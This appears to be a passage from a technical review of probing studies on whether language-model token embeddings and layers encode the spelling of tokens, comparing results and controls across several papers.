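LLaMA2-7B's 51% on the N-th letter test is well above chance, because the probe had to choose among all the single-character tokens in the vocabulary, including capitals and characters from other scripts. For BERT and LLaMA2, accuracy was fairly high for the first three and last three characters of a token and below 50% for those in between.

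Hiraoka and Okazaki found that the last two characters were slightly easier to predict than the first two, so their results do not show that the first letter is encoded better than the others. They suggest that the last two are easier because English endings depend on grammar, as with the -ly of many adverbs.

Hiraoka and Okazaki ran the models on whole words and trained probes on the final output vectors. CANINE receives every character of the word, so its results show how high a score one could expect. Its probe got only 84% of characters right from the front and 77% from the back, so some of the errors in this test must come from the probe or from the difficulty of packing a whole word into one vector. LLaMA2-7B scored 55% and 47% on the same words, far below CANINE.

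Those LLaMA2 scores are only a little higher than the 51% and 42% from its embeddings, even though the vectors had passed through all the model's layers. The comparison is rough because the words differed from the tokens in the embedding test, but it suggests that the later layers don't automatically add the missing letters when the text doesn't require spelling.

Hiraoka and Inui simplified the N-th letter test by using only lowercase tokens, so the probe chose among 26 letters. The number of suitable tokens varied a lot between models.

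| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens in the test | First letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,256 | 19,724 | over 80% |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 47,833 | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 18,973 | over 80% |
| Amber-6.7B | 32,000 | 6,130 | much lower |

The probe's accuracy fell at each position from the second letter to the fifth. When Hiraoka and Inui prompted the models to spell the same tokens, every model got at least 94% of first letters and 70% of fifth letters right, and the gap between the model and the probe grew with each position. They concluded that models take the first letter from the embedding but get the later ones from higher layers.

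Hiraoka and Inui treat Amber as a special case whose embeddings contain little or no spelling. Its small vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA2-7B's is the same size and a probe did recover letters from its embeddings. A simpler explanation may be that Amber's probe had too little training data, only about 5,500 tokens against 17,000 or more for the other models. Hiraoka and Inui think this is unlikely, since probes trained on Amber's hidden states did reasonably well with the same number of tokens. But those hidden states came from a model that was about to write the letter, and a probe may need far fewer examples to detect a letter in that case. Training LLaMA3's embedding probe on 5,500 tokens would show how much the number of tokens matters.

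### How much the low scores count against full spelling

The N-th letter results weaken the claim that embeddings hold the full spelling. They come from larger and newer models than most of the evidence for that claim, and the probes could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. If a probe got each letter of a five-letter token right 51% of the time, independently of the others, it would spell only 3.5% of such tokens correctly. SpellingBee correctly spelled about a third of GPT-2's vocabulary.

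The probes' results differ partly because their inputs differ. SpellingBee receives the letters it has already written, which help it predict "r" after "l-i-b-e", while an N-th letter probe has to predict the fifth letter from the embedding alone. A model prompted to spell a token also receives its own earlier letters, so the growing gap that Hiraoka and Inui found does not measure only what the embeddings lack. An embedding probe that also received the earlier letters would be a fairer comparison.

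Fixed positions also make the task harder. The "i" of "-ing" is the fourth letter of "making" and the fifth of "running". If an embedding encodes that a token ends in "-ing" and has seven letters, those two facts determine the position of the "i", but a probe for the fifth letter has to learn to combine them, and to do the same for every other ending. With fewer than 20,000 training tokens, it may well fail. A low score can therefore mean that the embedding stores the letters, but not by numbered position.

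There is good evidence that embeddings encode later letters in some form. In Kaushal and Mahowald's letter-presence test on GPT-J, recall fell far more slowly with letter position than accuracy does in the N-th letter tests. The two results are compatible if embeddings mostly encode which letters a token contains and encode their positions much less precisely. Hiraoka and Okazaki drew the same conclusion, though their own substring test supports it less well than Kaushal and Mahowald's data do.

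Evidence about the last letter also counts against the idea that only the first letter is special. Hiraoka and Inui tested only the first five letters, so they never tested the last letter of longer tokens. Hiraoka and Okazaki found that final letters were at least as easy to recover as initial ones, and Acharya and colleagues found that embeddings supply most of what linear probes can recover about a word's last letter.

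However, the first-letter scores may be too high. Neither N-th letter study kept close relatives of the test tokens out of the training data. SpellingBee's score fell sharply when Itzhak and Levy removed such relatives. The N-th letter scores would probably fall too, and the first-letter scores might fall most, since related words nearly always start with the same letter.

The difference between first letters and full spellings also appears in model output. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B ten examples in the prompt and asked for either a token's first letter or its full spelling. The model's first-letter answers were good at every token length, but its full spellings got worse as tokens got longer. This is consistent with first letters being easier to retrieve, but doesn't show whether the later letters are missing from the embedding or just harder for the model to extract.

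The results suggest that, besides a token's length and first letter, embeddings contain a good deal of information about its ending and about which letters occur in it. Probes have the most trouble recovering the order of the letters in the middle.

### Why linear probes worked in one study and failed in another

Hiraoka and Inui mention only in a footnote that their linear classifier failed, and they give no scores. Their study differs in nearly every respect from that of MW and JB, whose linear probes succeeded.

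| | MW and JB | Hiraoka and Inui |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Amber-6.7B |
| Task | does the token begin with this letter? | which letter stands at position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5? |
| Tokens | all 46,893 made up only of letters | lowercase, word-initial, at least five letters |
| Training tokens | up to 46,893 | about 5,500 to 43,000 |
| Tokens scored | the whole set, including training tokens | a held-out tenth |
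| Linear result | 98.7% of first letters | failed, no scores given |

Testing on tokens the probe had already seen must account for some of the gap, and perhaps most of it for rare letters, but is unlikely to account for all of it. If half of the labels are "yes", a linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit random yes-or-no labels for only about 8,000 tokens. The 4,266 tokens that begin with S, plus an equal number of others, already exceed that limit, and the S probe also had to classify about 38,000 more as not beginning with S. GPT-J's embeddings therefore probably have a real direction for at least the common first letters.

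It is unclear from the footnote whether the linear classifier failed at all five positions or only at the later ones. If it failed only at the later ones, the results hardly conflict, since MW and JB published no scores for second or third letters.

GPT-J's all-letter tokens include very short tokens, which are easier to spell, and many near-duplicates that begin with the same letter, such as a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Hiraoka and Inui excluded both, which made their test harder for any probe. But the MLP still got over 80% of first letters right on the remaining tokens, so the filter alone would not make a linear probe fail completely.

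Gemma's probes were trained on about 43,000 tokens, nearly as many as GPT-J's, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure on all four models.

Newer models could store letters in a less linear way. The results of Acharya and colleagues count against this, because their linear probes recovered first letters from the embeddings of 16 models, including recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some of their test words shared tokens with the training words. Researchers also routinely train linear first-letter probes on hidden states, which the network computes from the embeddings. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that break hidden states down into interpretable features, uses the direction found by such a probe as the correct answer when judging other methods.

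The remaining possible explanation is how the researchers trained the linear probe. The entries of an embedding are often very small numbers, so a linear probe needs large weights to give a confident answer. The weight vectors of MW and JB had lengths of around 120, so a typical weight among the 4,096 in each vector was almost 2. Training starts from weights near zero and changes them a little at a time, so it may stop long before they are large enough. This is less of a problem for an MLP because it multiplies the signal through several layers. Acharya and colleagues avoided the problem by first rescaling the entries to a common range. Hiraoka and Inui don't mention rescaling, and they stopped training early based on the training loss.

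This is a guess, but it would explain why linear probes failed on LLaMA3-8B in one study and worked on Llama-3 models in another. An easy check would be to rescale the embeddings, train linear probes on the tokens that Hiraoka and Inui used, keep related words on the same side of the split, and report results for each position separately.

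## The view that probes partly read things that go along with spelling

The letters in an English word are correlated with its grammar, length and meaning. Most adverbs contain a y, a ten-letter word is more likely to contain an e than a three-letter word is, and "teacher" begins with all the letters of "teach". A probe could therefore guess many of a token's letters even if the embedding encoded only those three properties. The sceptical view is that such guesses account for part of every published probing score, and the disagreement is about how large that part is.

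### Related words

SpellingBee can reuse the spellings of related words in its training data. To prevent this, Itzhak and Levy's strict test removes each test token's nearest neighbours from the training data, then any other token with the same lemma. SpellingBee trained on 32,000 tokens in every condition, so a smaller training set can't explain the lower scores after filtering.

| Embeddings | No filter | Similarity filter | Both filters |
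|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT2-Medium | 32.9% | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| AraBERT-Large | 40.9% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

With both filters, exact match falls by 42% to 52%. The lemma filter adds little, presumably because most forms of a word are already among its nearest neighbours. About half of SpellingBee's correct spellings seem to have depended on related words in the training data.

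The drop is larger on whole words, where RoBERTa-Base falls from 43.0% to 9.6% with the similarity filter, a loss of more than three-quarters. This may overstate how much of its success came from relatives, because CharacterBERT, which builds each word's vector from the letters, also falls, from 28.2% to 12.9%. Its vectors encode the same letters whichever words the probe trains on, so the filter must remove something besides the shortcut. Words with similar CharacterBERT vectors probably look alike, and a probe learning to read letters may learn most from words that look like the test word.

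The filtered scores are therefore probably too low, while the unfiltered ones are too high. CharacterBERT gives some idea of a good filtered score. RoBERTa-Base's exact match score is about three-quarters of CharacterBERT's, even though RoBERTa-Base, unlike CharacterBERT, isn't given the spelling of its tokens.

Kaushal and Mahowald kept tokens with the same lemma on one side of the split but didn't remove near neighbours. Lemmatizers strip inflections such as the plural -s but leave endings such as -ly, so "subtle" and "subtly" could end up on opposite sides. Sato and Sasano tried a different split on a small model they had trained on whole words. When they probed for a letter, they grouped words by the letter before it, so that "slip" and "slide" could not help the probe find the l in "slope". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, losing about a third of its margin over chance.

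### Length

Embeddings encode token length fairly well, and length alone can raise a letter-presence score. Suppose that each position in a token holds an e with probability 0.1, and that half of the tokens have 3 letters and half have 10. The chance that a token contains at least one e is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 for the short tokens and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651 for the long ones. With 1,000 tokens of each length, the expected counts are:

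| | 3 letters | 10 letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an e | 271 | 651 | 922 |
| Contains no e | 729 | 349 | 1,078 |

The set can be balanced by randomly discarding tokens without an e until 922 remain. A probe that predicts an e in every long token and in no short one then correctly classifies 651 of the 922 tokens with an e (70.6%). It correctly classifies about 67.6% of the tokens without one, since random discarding leaves the original share (729 of 1,078) unchanged on average. Its overall accuracy is about 69%, even though it has no information about which letters a token contains.

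Sato and Sasano removed this advantage by giving the "yes" and "no" tokens the same distribution of lengths. They point out that length also correlates with meaning, since short words are often common function words like "the".

| Embeddings | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT, uncased | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT | 69.6% | 66.7% |
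| BERT-Tiny | 63.3% | 60.8% |

Sato and Sasano trained the last two models themselves. Matching lowers each model's score by two to four points, or 10% to 19% of its margin over chance. This drop is much smaller than the 19 points in the example because real token lengths vary less, and because a probe that can already detect a letter gains little from information about length.

Even this small drop may overstate the effect of length. For most letters, the tokens that contain the letter are a minority and are longer than average, so matching by length replaces short tokens that lack the letter with longer ones. Longer tokens are harder to classify even when lengths are matched. The nanoGPT probe classified 80.4% of tokens of up to three letters correctly, and 62.3% of tokens of seven or more.

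### The disputed 93.7 for GPT-J

Sato and Sasano claim, only in a footnote, that 93.7 is the score for z alone, but Kaushal and Mahowald describe it as an average over all 26 letters. Accuracy and F1 should be close on a balanced set, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain why Sato and Sasano got only 88.0.

The per-letter scores in the original paper show that it can't be that average. MW and JB read the graph of these scores as running from about 83 to 94, and U, A, O and E got at most 86. Even if the four vowels all scored 86 and the other 22 letters all scored 94, the average would be

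(4 × 86 + 22 × 94) / 26 = 92.8.

More realistically, the 17 letters without a stated score might fall midway between those four vowels and the five rare letters that scored over 93. The average would then be between 89 and 90, close to Sato and Sasano's 88.0.

The reported spread also suggests that the 93.7 figure comes from a single letter. An average over 26 separately trained probes should vary little between splits, especially in the random-vector control, where each probe is guessing. Yet the control for cased BERT has a standard deviation of more than five points. That the letter is z is harder to confirm, because 93.7 would fit any of the five rare letters. One guess is that the program overwrote its result after each letter, which would leave only the result for z, the last letter of the alphabet.

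If Sato and Sasano are right, the same error affects the other models' scores in that comparison, and GPT-J's probes are wrong about 12% of the time, not 6%.

### Grammar

About 12% of words in American English contain a y, compared with 85% of adverbs. A probe that could detect adverbs would therefore do well on them by predicting a y in every one. Kaushal and Mahowald found signs of this in their GPT-J probes. The y probe's four most confident predictions were for "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically".

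To measure how well grammar alone predicts a token's letters, Kaushal and Mahowald trained the same kind of probe on grammatical tags instead of embeddings. One set of tags came from spaCy, a standard language-processing library, which tags "Jane" as a proper noun and a person. But spaCy is designed for whole words, and many tokens are fragments, so they also trained their own tagger. It takes a token's GPT-J embedding and outputs a probability for each part of speech and each type of name. The letter probe receives only those probabilities.

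| Letter | spaCy tags, F1 | GPT-J tagger, F1 | Random vectors, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 52.3 | 61.2 | 49.7 |
| s | 64.6 | 66.8 | 40.3 |
| y | 62.0 | 64.9 | 48.7 |
| e | 62.1 | 62.3 | 47.3 |
| b | 48.9 | 55.1 | 48.3 |
| q | 43.8 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Grammar helps most with s, which marks plurals and some verb forms, and with y. It gives little or no help with b and q.

The true figure probably lies between the two averages. The spaCy score is likely too low because the library has to tag fragments such as "ictionary". The score from the GPT-J tagger may be too high because the tagger's probabilities come from the embedding and may contain some information about the letters. If the tagger has learned that tokens ending in "-ing" tend to be verbs, its output partly reflects that ending. But the tagger was not very accurate, and a better one might have extracted more grammar.

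Grammatical tags predict a token's letters much less well than the full embedding does. The tags give an F1 of about 62 for e, while the GPT-J embeddings give at least 83. For q, the tags are close to chance and the embeddings score over 93. If the probes relied mainly on grammar, s and y would score well above the other letters. In GPT-J's scores, s is only slightly better than its neighbours, and the highest-scoring letters are rare ones with no grammatical role.

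Sato and Sasano's training experiments suggest that models can also learn real spelling through grammar, so a correlation between adverbs and the letter y doesn't always undermine the probe's result. The model may have used that correlation to learn which tokens contain a y, or it may have learned only which tokens are adverbs, with the probe predicting the y from that. The tag experiment can't distinguish these cases.

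The tags also leave out other properties that correlate with letters. Kaushal and Mahowald mention that English words beginning with fl-, such as "flap", "flutter" and "flicker", are often about movement. Rare letters may be common in names and loanwords from particular languages, which could explain some of the high scores for q and z. MW and JB suggest that embeddings may encode sound, since GPT-3 often produces misspellings that sound right, such as "NICKSON". Sound would be hard to separate from spelling in most words, but probes could be tested on silent letters. If a probe finds the k in "knock" as easily as the k in "kettle", it isn't relying on sound alone.

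### What probing controls can and cannot rule out

The MLP probe that Kaushal and Mahowald used on GPT-J had about 34 million weights, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It could easily memorise its training data, but that wouldn't help it with held-out tokens. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives tokens random labels, would be uninformative in a study that holds out tokens, because every probe would score at chance on the held-out labels.

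A control test with random labels would be informative for MW and JB's first-letter probes, which they scored on tokens from the training data. They could assign every token a random first letter, train 26 new directions and measure what percentage of the random letters these directions recover. If that percentage were close to the original 98.7%, the original result would be weak evidence about GPT-J.

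When a flexible probe is tested on held-out tokens, the danger is that it combines several clues. When Hewitt and Liang compared probes for parts of speech, their MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error that the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined a sign of a plural with a sign of a proper name. An MLP trained to predict letters could combine length, grammar and topic in the same way.

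Using a linear probe only partly prevents it from reading things that go along with spelling. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama and Qwen models could predict one numerical attribute from representations that mainly encoded another.

The random-vector control rules out letter frequencies and general knowledge of English as explanations, but it doesn't rule out any of the shortcuts described above, because random vectors carry no clues to length or grammar and don't place related words close together.

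Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a more demanding baseline, in which the same classifier is trained on simpler representations such as static word vectors. The comparisons with GloVe do this for spelling. In Kaushal and Mahowald's comparison, GloVe scores 67.6 and GPT-J scores 93.7. This comparison is fair even if both figures turn out to be for the letter z, but it is imperfect because GPT-J may also encode meaning and grammar better than GloVe does.

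*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on test questions, requires two controls for any probe: a task with random labels, and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of items. For letter presence, that classifier would combine length, grammatical tags, word frequency and perhaps GloVe vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald tested grammar, and Sato and Sasano dealt with length, but neither pair combined them.

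*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) discusses two methods that could separate letters from their correlates. In conditional probing, which dates from 2021, one probe receives only control variables, such as length and grammar, and another receives the same variables plus the embedding. The second probe's improvement over the first shows what the embedding adds. The paper's own method, the encoding probe, predicts the model's vector from a list of known properties. A researcher could predict embeddings from letters, length, grammar and meaning, then leave out the letters and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If it got no worse, the letters would explain nothing beyond what the other properties already explain.

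Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that there is no real difference between a probe that reads a property from a vector and a probe that learns the task, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. They also show that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence.

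The same reasoning applies to spelling, because if every row of an embedding table is different, the row identifies the token, and the token determines the spelling. Strictly speaking, even a table of random vectors therefore contains the spelling of every token, and a long enough lookup list could recover it. It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the spelling, and Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers need a formal definition of ease. Testing on held-out tokens provides a practical definition, because a lookup list for the training tokens doesn't cover them. To score above chance, the probe needs a rule that carries over from the training tokens to the held-out ones. Trained embeddings, unlike random vectors, support such a rule, though it may predict spelling from grammar or meaning.

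### What survives the controls

No study has applied all of these controls together, so the remaining evidence comes from separate experiments. With lengths matched, GPT-J's embeddings score 84.0%, about 23 points above the better of the two grammar baselines. Removing near neighbours would probably reduce that margin, as it did for SpellingBee, but nobody has tried it on this task.

Filtering lowers SpellingBee's partial scores less than its exact ones. With both filters, its chrF on RoBERTa-Large is 34.8, compared with 48.7 without them and 7.0 for random vectors. After Itzhak and Levy remove the near neighbours, SpellingBee hardly ever spells a token of six or more characters exactly, but it still gets parts of many tokens right. It turned " Winner" into " Womer", "Copy" into "Cople" and " prolific" into " promistic". Grammar could explain the "-ic" in " promistic", but not the "pro".

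Some of the shortcuts are also less useful for predicting first letters. A token's length reveals little about its first letter, and English mostly marks grammar at the ends of words. Hiraoka and Inui's first-letter scores of over 80% on three models are therefore unlikely to come from length or grammar, but they could still come from related words, which the study didn't filter out.

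## Where in the layers the spelling appears

If embeddings hold only part of a token's spelling, the layers must supply the rest whenever the model spells the token correctly. Hiraoka and Inui argue that the middle and upper layers do this. Their evidence comes from probes on every layer, from individual neurons and from attention weights. But nearly all of it concerns the positions where the model writes the letters, not the position of the token being spelled.

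### Spelling from a prompt

Hiraoka and Inui first tested how well their four models spell. The prompt gave three examples ("hello", "world" and "orange", each followed by a colon and its letters separated by spaces) and then a new token, such as "libert :". The correct answer was "l i b e r t", with no letter missing or added. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 58.9%, though Amber rarely missed a first letter.

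The four models hardly got worse at spelling tokens in full as length increased from 5 to 14 letters, unlike the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which did worse on longer tokens. Hiraoka and Inui had left out models of around 3 billion parameters because those models spelled too poorly in preliminary trials.

The prompt doesn't contain the letters of "libert", so LLaMA3-8B's weights must encode the spelling of nearly all these tokens in some form, whether in the embedding table, the layers, or both.

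### Letters layer by layer

To find where spelling information appears in the model, Hiraoka and Inui trained MLP probes to predict a token's letters from the hidden states of each layer. For the third letter of "token", the input ends in "token : t o", and the probe reads the vector at "o", just before the model would write "k". For the first letter, it reads the vector at the colon.

In LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy reached a moderate peak in the early layers, fell in the middle of the network, and then climbed until the probes were almost always right. Hiraoka and Inui call the layer with the sharpest improvement the "breakthrough", and locate it by averaging the gains for the second to fifth letters. It came at about 0.45 of the network's depth in LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. Amber's improvement was smaller. Accuracy rose again in the last two layers. The breakthrough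 came at about the same depth when the researchers separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces.

Hiraoka and Inui also point to a dip at the first layer of LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, and suggest that this layer may disrupt the character information in the embeddings. A simpler explanation is that the curve switches there from the target token to the positions after it. Before the first layer, the vector at "o" is just the embedding of "o", which is the same for every target token with an o in that place, so a probe could do little more than predict the letter that usually comes next. The colon's embedding is the same for all target tokens, so a probe there would already be at its floor and could hardly drop further. The leftmost point therefore most likely comes from the embedding of the target token. If so, the dip shows only that one layer of attention has not yet brought much information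 from the token to the positions after it.

### Neurons and attention

Each layer contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. Hiraoka and Inui scored every neuron by its contribution to the probability P of the correct next letter:

score = (a / 20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)].

Here a is the neuron's actual activation, and P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. The sum approximates the total change in P as the activation goes from zero to a. If the probability of "k" is 0.3 when the activation is zero and 0.7 when it is a, the score is about 0.4.

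They did this for 1,000 tokens and kept the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for at least 750 of them. They repeated the selection for each letter position. The selected neurons formed two clusters, one in the middle layers, roughly around the breakthrough, and one near the end. First-letter neurons were more common in the middle cluster, and neurons for later letters were more common in the final one. The first letter also had the most neurons specific to it.

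Switching off the 100 most influential neurons for a given letter position in LLaMA3-8B impaired spelling modestly for the first and second letters and much more from the third letter on. Hiraoka and Inui infer that the model starts a spelling with a general mechanism that reads the embedding, then relies on context and more specialised neurons for later letters.

The selection rule makes these neurons poor evidence about where spellings are stored. A neuron that ranks highly for 750 different tokens can't hold the spelling of any one of them. It is also unlikely to represent a particular letter, since no letter comes close to filling the same position in three-quarters of tokens. These neurons more likely belong to a general spelling routine, which might track the position in the word or make the model output a single letter. If the layers do store spellings, some neurons should supply the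 b in "libert" and a few related tokens, but the rule discards such neurons.

For 1,000 tokens that each model spelled correctly, Hiraoka and Inui measured how much attention the target token received from itself, the colon and the letters, averaged over all the heads in each layer. In three of the four models, this attention peaked at the breakthrough layer. Amber was the exception, which they attributed to a lack of character information in its embeddings.

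Attention copies information from one position to another. If the letters become readable at "o" in the same layer where "o" and its neighbours attend most to "token", the most likely reason is that attention has just copied information from "token". The breakthrough then marks when that information arrived, and the spelling may have been present at the position of "token" much earlier.

### What a probe before the next letter can detect

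At the end of "token : t o", the model has to output "k". It converts the last-layer vector at that position into probabilities for the next token, so if it is going to output "k", that vector must indicate "k". A probe that finds "k" there is reading the model's answer. Hiraoka and Inui note that final-layer probe accuracy closely matches the model's spelling accuracy and take this as support for their set-up, but the match would also be expected if the probe were reading the coming output. They come close to this point when they suggest that the final layers may act like "a character-level language model".

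If the prompt were "t o k e n : t o" instead, the model could copy the "k" from the prompt. A probe at the last position would find the letter only after attention had copied it there, perhaps halfway through the network, even though it was in the input from the start. A late jump at the last position therefore fits at least three accounts of the original prompt, which make different predictions for the position of "token".

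| Account | Letters readable at the token's own position |
|---|---|
| The embedding holds the letters, and attention moves them | from the embedding onward |
| Early layers add the letters to the token's vector, and attention moves them | only after the early layers |
| Attention moves the token's identity, and later layers look up the letters | poorly at every layer |

A like-for-like test would train the same probes on the same tokens, but read the vector at "token" in every layer. That vector receives information only from earlier text, so the probe can't use the letters written after it. It also can't pick up a letter the model is about to output, because the next output is the colon. Probes that read the vector just before the next letter can use both the letters already written and the one about to be output, which gives them an advantage over the embedding probes.

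Even a rise in probe accuracy at the token's own position would have two possible explanations. If the earlier text gives no clue to the spelling, everything the layers add there comes from applying their weights to the token's embedding. They may look up letters that the embedding doesn't encode, or just rearrange what it does encode into a form that is easier for a probe to read. An MLP probe on the embedding can do some of that rearranging, so a rise is stronger evidence that the layers' weights store spelling knowledge when it is measured with an MLP than with a linear probe.

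### Probes at the word's own tokens

The study of 16 models by Acharya and colleagues comes closest to this test. They probed the word's own tokens, the last token of the same neutral sentence (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*), and the last token of a question such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. The table gives approximate accuracies, averaged over the models, for prompts without worked examples.

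| Where the probe reads | First letter | Last letter | Most frequent letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from simple facts about the word | 46% | 55% | 44% |
| Word's tokens, embeddings | 73% | 78% | 58% |
| Word's tokens, best layer | 97% | 86% | 61% |
| End of the sentence, best layer | 89% | 66% | 53% |
| End of the question, best layer | 99% | 90% | 73% |

The layers add some spelling information at the word's own position, and the gain is largest for the first letter. But some of that gain probably comes from how the test handles words with several tokens. The words follow a quotation mark instead of a space, so the tokenizer probably split many of them. For the first letter, the probe received the average of the tokens' vectors. An average of embeddings doesn't show which token came first, but attention can add that information in the early layers. The embeddings would probably do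 better on single-token words. For the last letter, the probe received only the final token's vector. That token contains the letter, and the layers improved accuracy by only 8 points.

At the end of the question, Acharya and colleagues found the same two peaks as Hiraoka and Inui. For the last letter, they saw a bump at about a tenth of the network's depth and a second rise past the halfway point. They suggest that early attention heads cause the bump by carrying the word's spelling to the nearby answer position, which could also explain the early peak in Hiraoka and Inui's curves. The information would then fade as other content replaces it, and return when the model needs it.

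To test whether the gain at the end of the question depends on the question itself, they also probed for the last letter when the prompt contained a different question about the same word, such as how many letters it has. About 70% of the gain depended on asking for the last letter, and only 8% came from asking a different question about the word's characters. The signal at that position is largely the answer to the question, as expected if the objection to Hiraoka and Inui's probes is right.

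The same study also has some evidence that the model does more than move spelling information from the word to the answer position. Probes at the end of the question did better than the best probes on the word's own tokens, by about 4 points for the last letter and 12 for the most frequent letter. Finding the most frequent letter may require combining several tokens, which would explain its gain. The last letter is in a single token, so its smaller gain is harder to explain. The upper layers may add knowledge, or they may make existing information easier to decode with a linear probe. Acharya and colleagues say their probes can't distinguish these possibilities.

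Models appear to build up much the same spelling information at the word's own position whether or not they have been asked to spell. In a follow-up, putting the question before the word rather than after it improved last-letter accuracy at the word's final token by only 2 points, and only 11 of the 16 models improved. Changing "The word" to "In the word" made a larger difference, of 4 points.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) compared positions in Qwen2.5-3B. Its linear probes predicted how many times a letter occurs in tokens and words that were absent from their training data.

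| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | count within that token | over 90% in the initial layers |
| Last token of the word | count within the whole word | over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | count within the whole word | under 80% |

In this study, the letters were easiest to read in the early layers and at the token itself. Probes did worst at the end of the prompt, where Hiraoka and Inui's probes became almost perfect. The difference makes sense if probes at that position mostly detect the answer the model is about to give. Hiraoka and Inui's models were about to write the correct letter, while the models in this study gave the right count only about a third of the time, close to chance.

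The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because Datta and colleagues balanced their words by letter count, but splitting the words into tokens undoes the balance. If a word with one z becomes three tokens, two of them have no z, so a probe that always answers "zero" does well. Word length also raises the whole-word scores. In a similar set of words, Acharya and colleagues predicted the count correctly 44% of the time from length alone, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count.

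### What the early layers do to a token's vector

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that when a model recalls a fact about a subject, early layers first add the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, and attention later moves the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt. Acharya and colleagues use this result as a comparison. Spelling could work the same way, with a token's letters among its attributes.

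Chanin and colleagues observed the second half of this process for first letters in Gemma-2-2B. They used activation patching, which replaces a vector at one position and layer with the vector from another run and checks how the output changes. In a sample prompt asking for a token's first letter, the information moved from the token to the answer position at around layer 18 of 26. Their other experiments also found that changes at the token's own position had little effect on the answer past layer 17. So for more than half of the network, the model's eventual answer depended on the vector at the token itself. This doesn't show whether the embedding or an early layer put the letter there.

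Studies of longer strings show a large change in the first few layers, mainly because attention collects information from earlier tokens, not because a token's own spelling emerges. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each character occurs in a string, using only the vector at its last token. F1 was low at the embedding, rose steeply within two or three layers and then levelled off or declined slightly. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at an F1 of about 0.16. The embedding score had to be low because the last token's embedding contains nothing about the tokens before it.

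*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used patching on two-token words in Llama2-7B and found that attention in layer 1 is the first component to bring information from the first token to the second. Patching its output alone closed 53% of the gap between the two inputs that the experiment compared, and patching later layers had little effect. In a study of multi-token words, it is therefore easy to mistake letters gathered from neighbouring tokens for letters recalled from within one token. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this problem by testing only single tokens.

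The layers contain some knowledge of how letters relate to tokens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed models text one character at a time and looked for the usual tokens in the hidden states. It recovered between 51% and 97% of them, depending on the model and dataset. Since the input contained only single characters, the layers must have computed which tokens they form. This makes it more plausible that layers can also supply the letters of a token, but a model could be good at recognising a word from its letters and still be poor at producing those letters.

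None of these studies probes the second to fifth letters of single tokens at the token's own position, which is what is in dispute. Hiraoka and Inui's procedure would only have to read a different position to test this, because a model processing "token : t o" computes the vectors at "token" in the same run as those at "o". If accuracy on these letters stayed near the embedding's level at every layer, the later layers would have to look the letters up after attention had moved the token's identity. If accuracy rose within the first few layers, the model would be adding the spelling to the token long before the breakthrough.

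## Whether the model uses the spelling that probes find

A probe can find letters that the model doesn't use, so MW and JB edited GPT-J's embeddings along the 26 first-letter directions from their linear probes and checked how its answers changed. They removed a token's own first letter from its embedding, then inserted a different one. If the model outputs the inserted letter, its later layers must respond to the direction that the probe found.

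### Removing the first-letter direction

The baseline was GPT-J's ordinary performance, about 96.7% of first letters right. MW and JB kept the same prompt but replaced the embedding of the token in question with an edited vector. If e is the embedding and w is the direction for the token's own first letter, the part of e that lies along w is

p = [(e · w) / (w · w)] × w,

and the edited embedding is e − k × p. The factor k sets the strength of the edit. With k = 1, the edit removes p completely, which projects the embedding onto the hyperplane perpendicular to w. With k = 2, it reflects the embedding across that hyperplane, and larger values push it further away from w. In the earlier two-entry example, where " peace" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and P had the weights (3, 4), p is (0.576, 0.768).

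| k | Edit | Edited embedding | Product with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 |
| 1 | projection | (0.224, −0.168) | 0 |
| 2 | reflection | (−0.352, −0.936) | −4.8 |
| 5 | further push | (−2.08, −3.24) | −19.2 |

MW and JB ran GPT-J on just over 1,000 edited tokens. They also applied the edits to all 46,893 all-letter tokens and picked the closest of the 26 directions for each one. They had already used this rule to identify 98.7% of first letters without the model.

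| k | GPT-J wrong | Closest-direction rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 97.5% |
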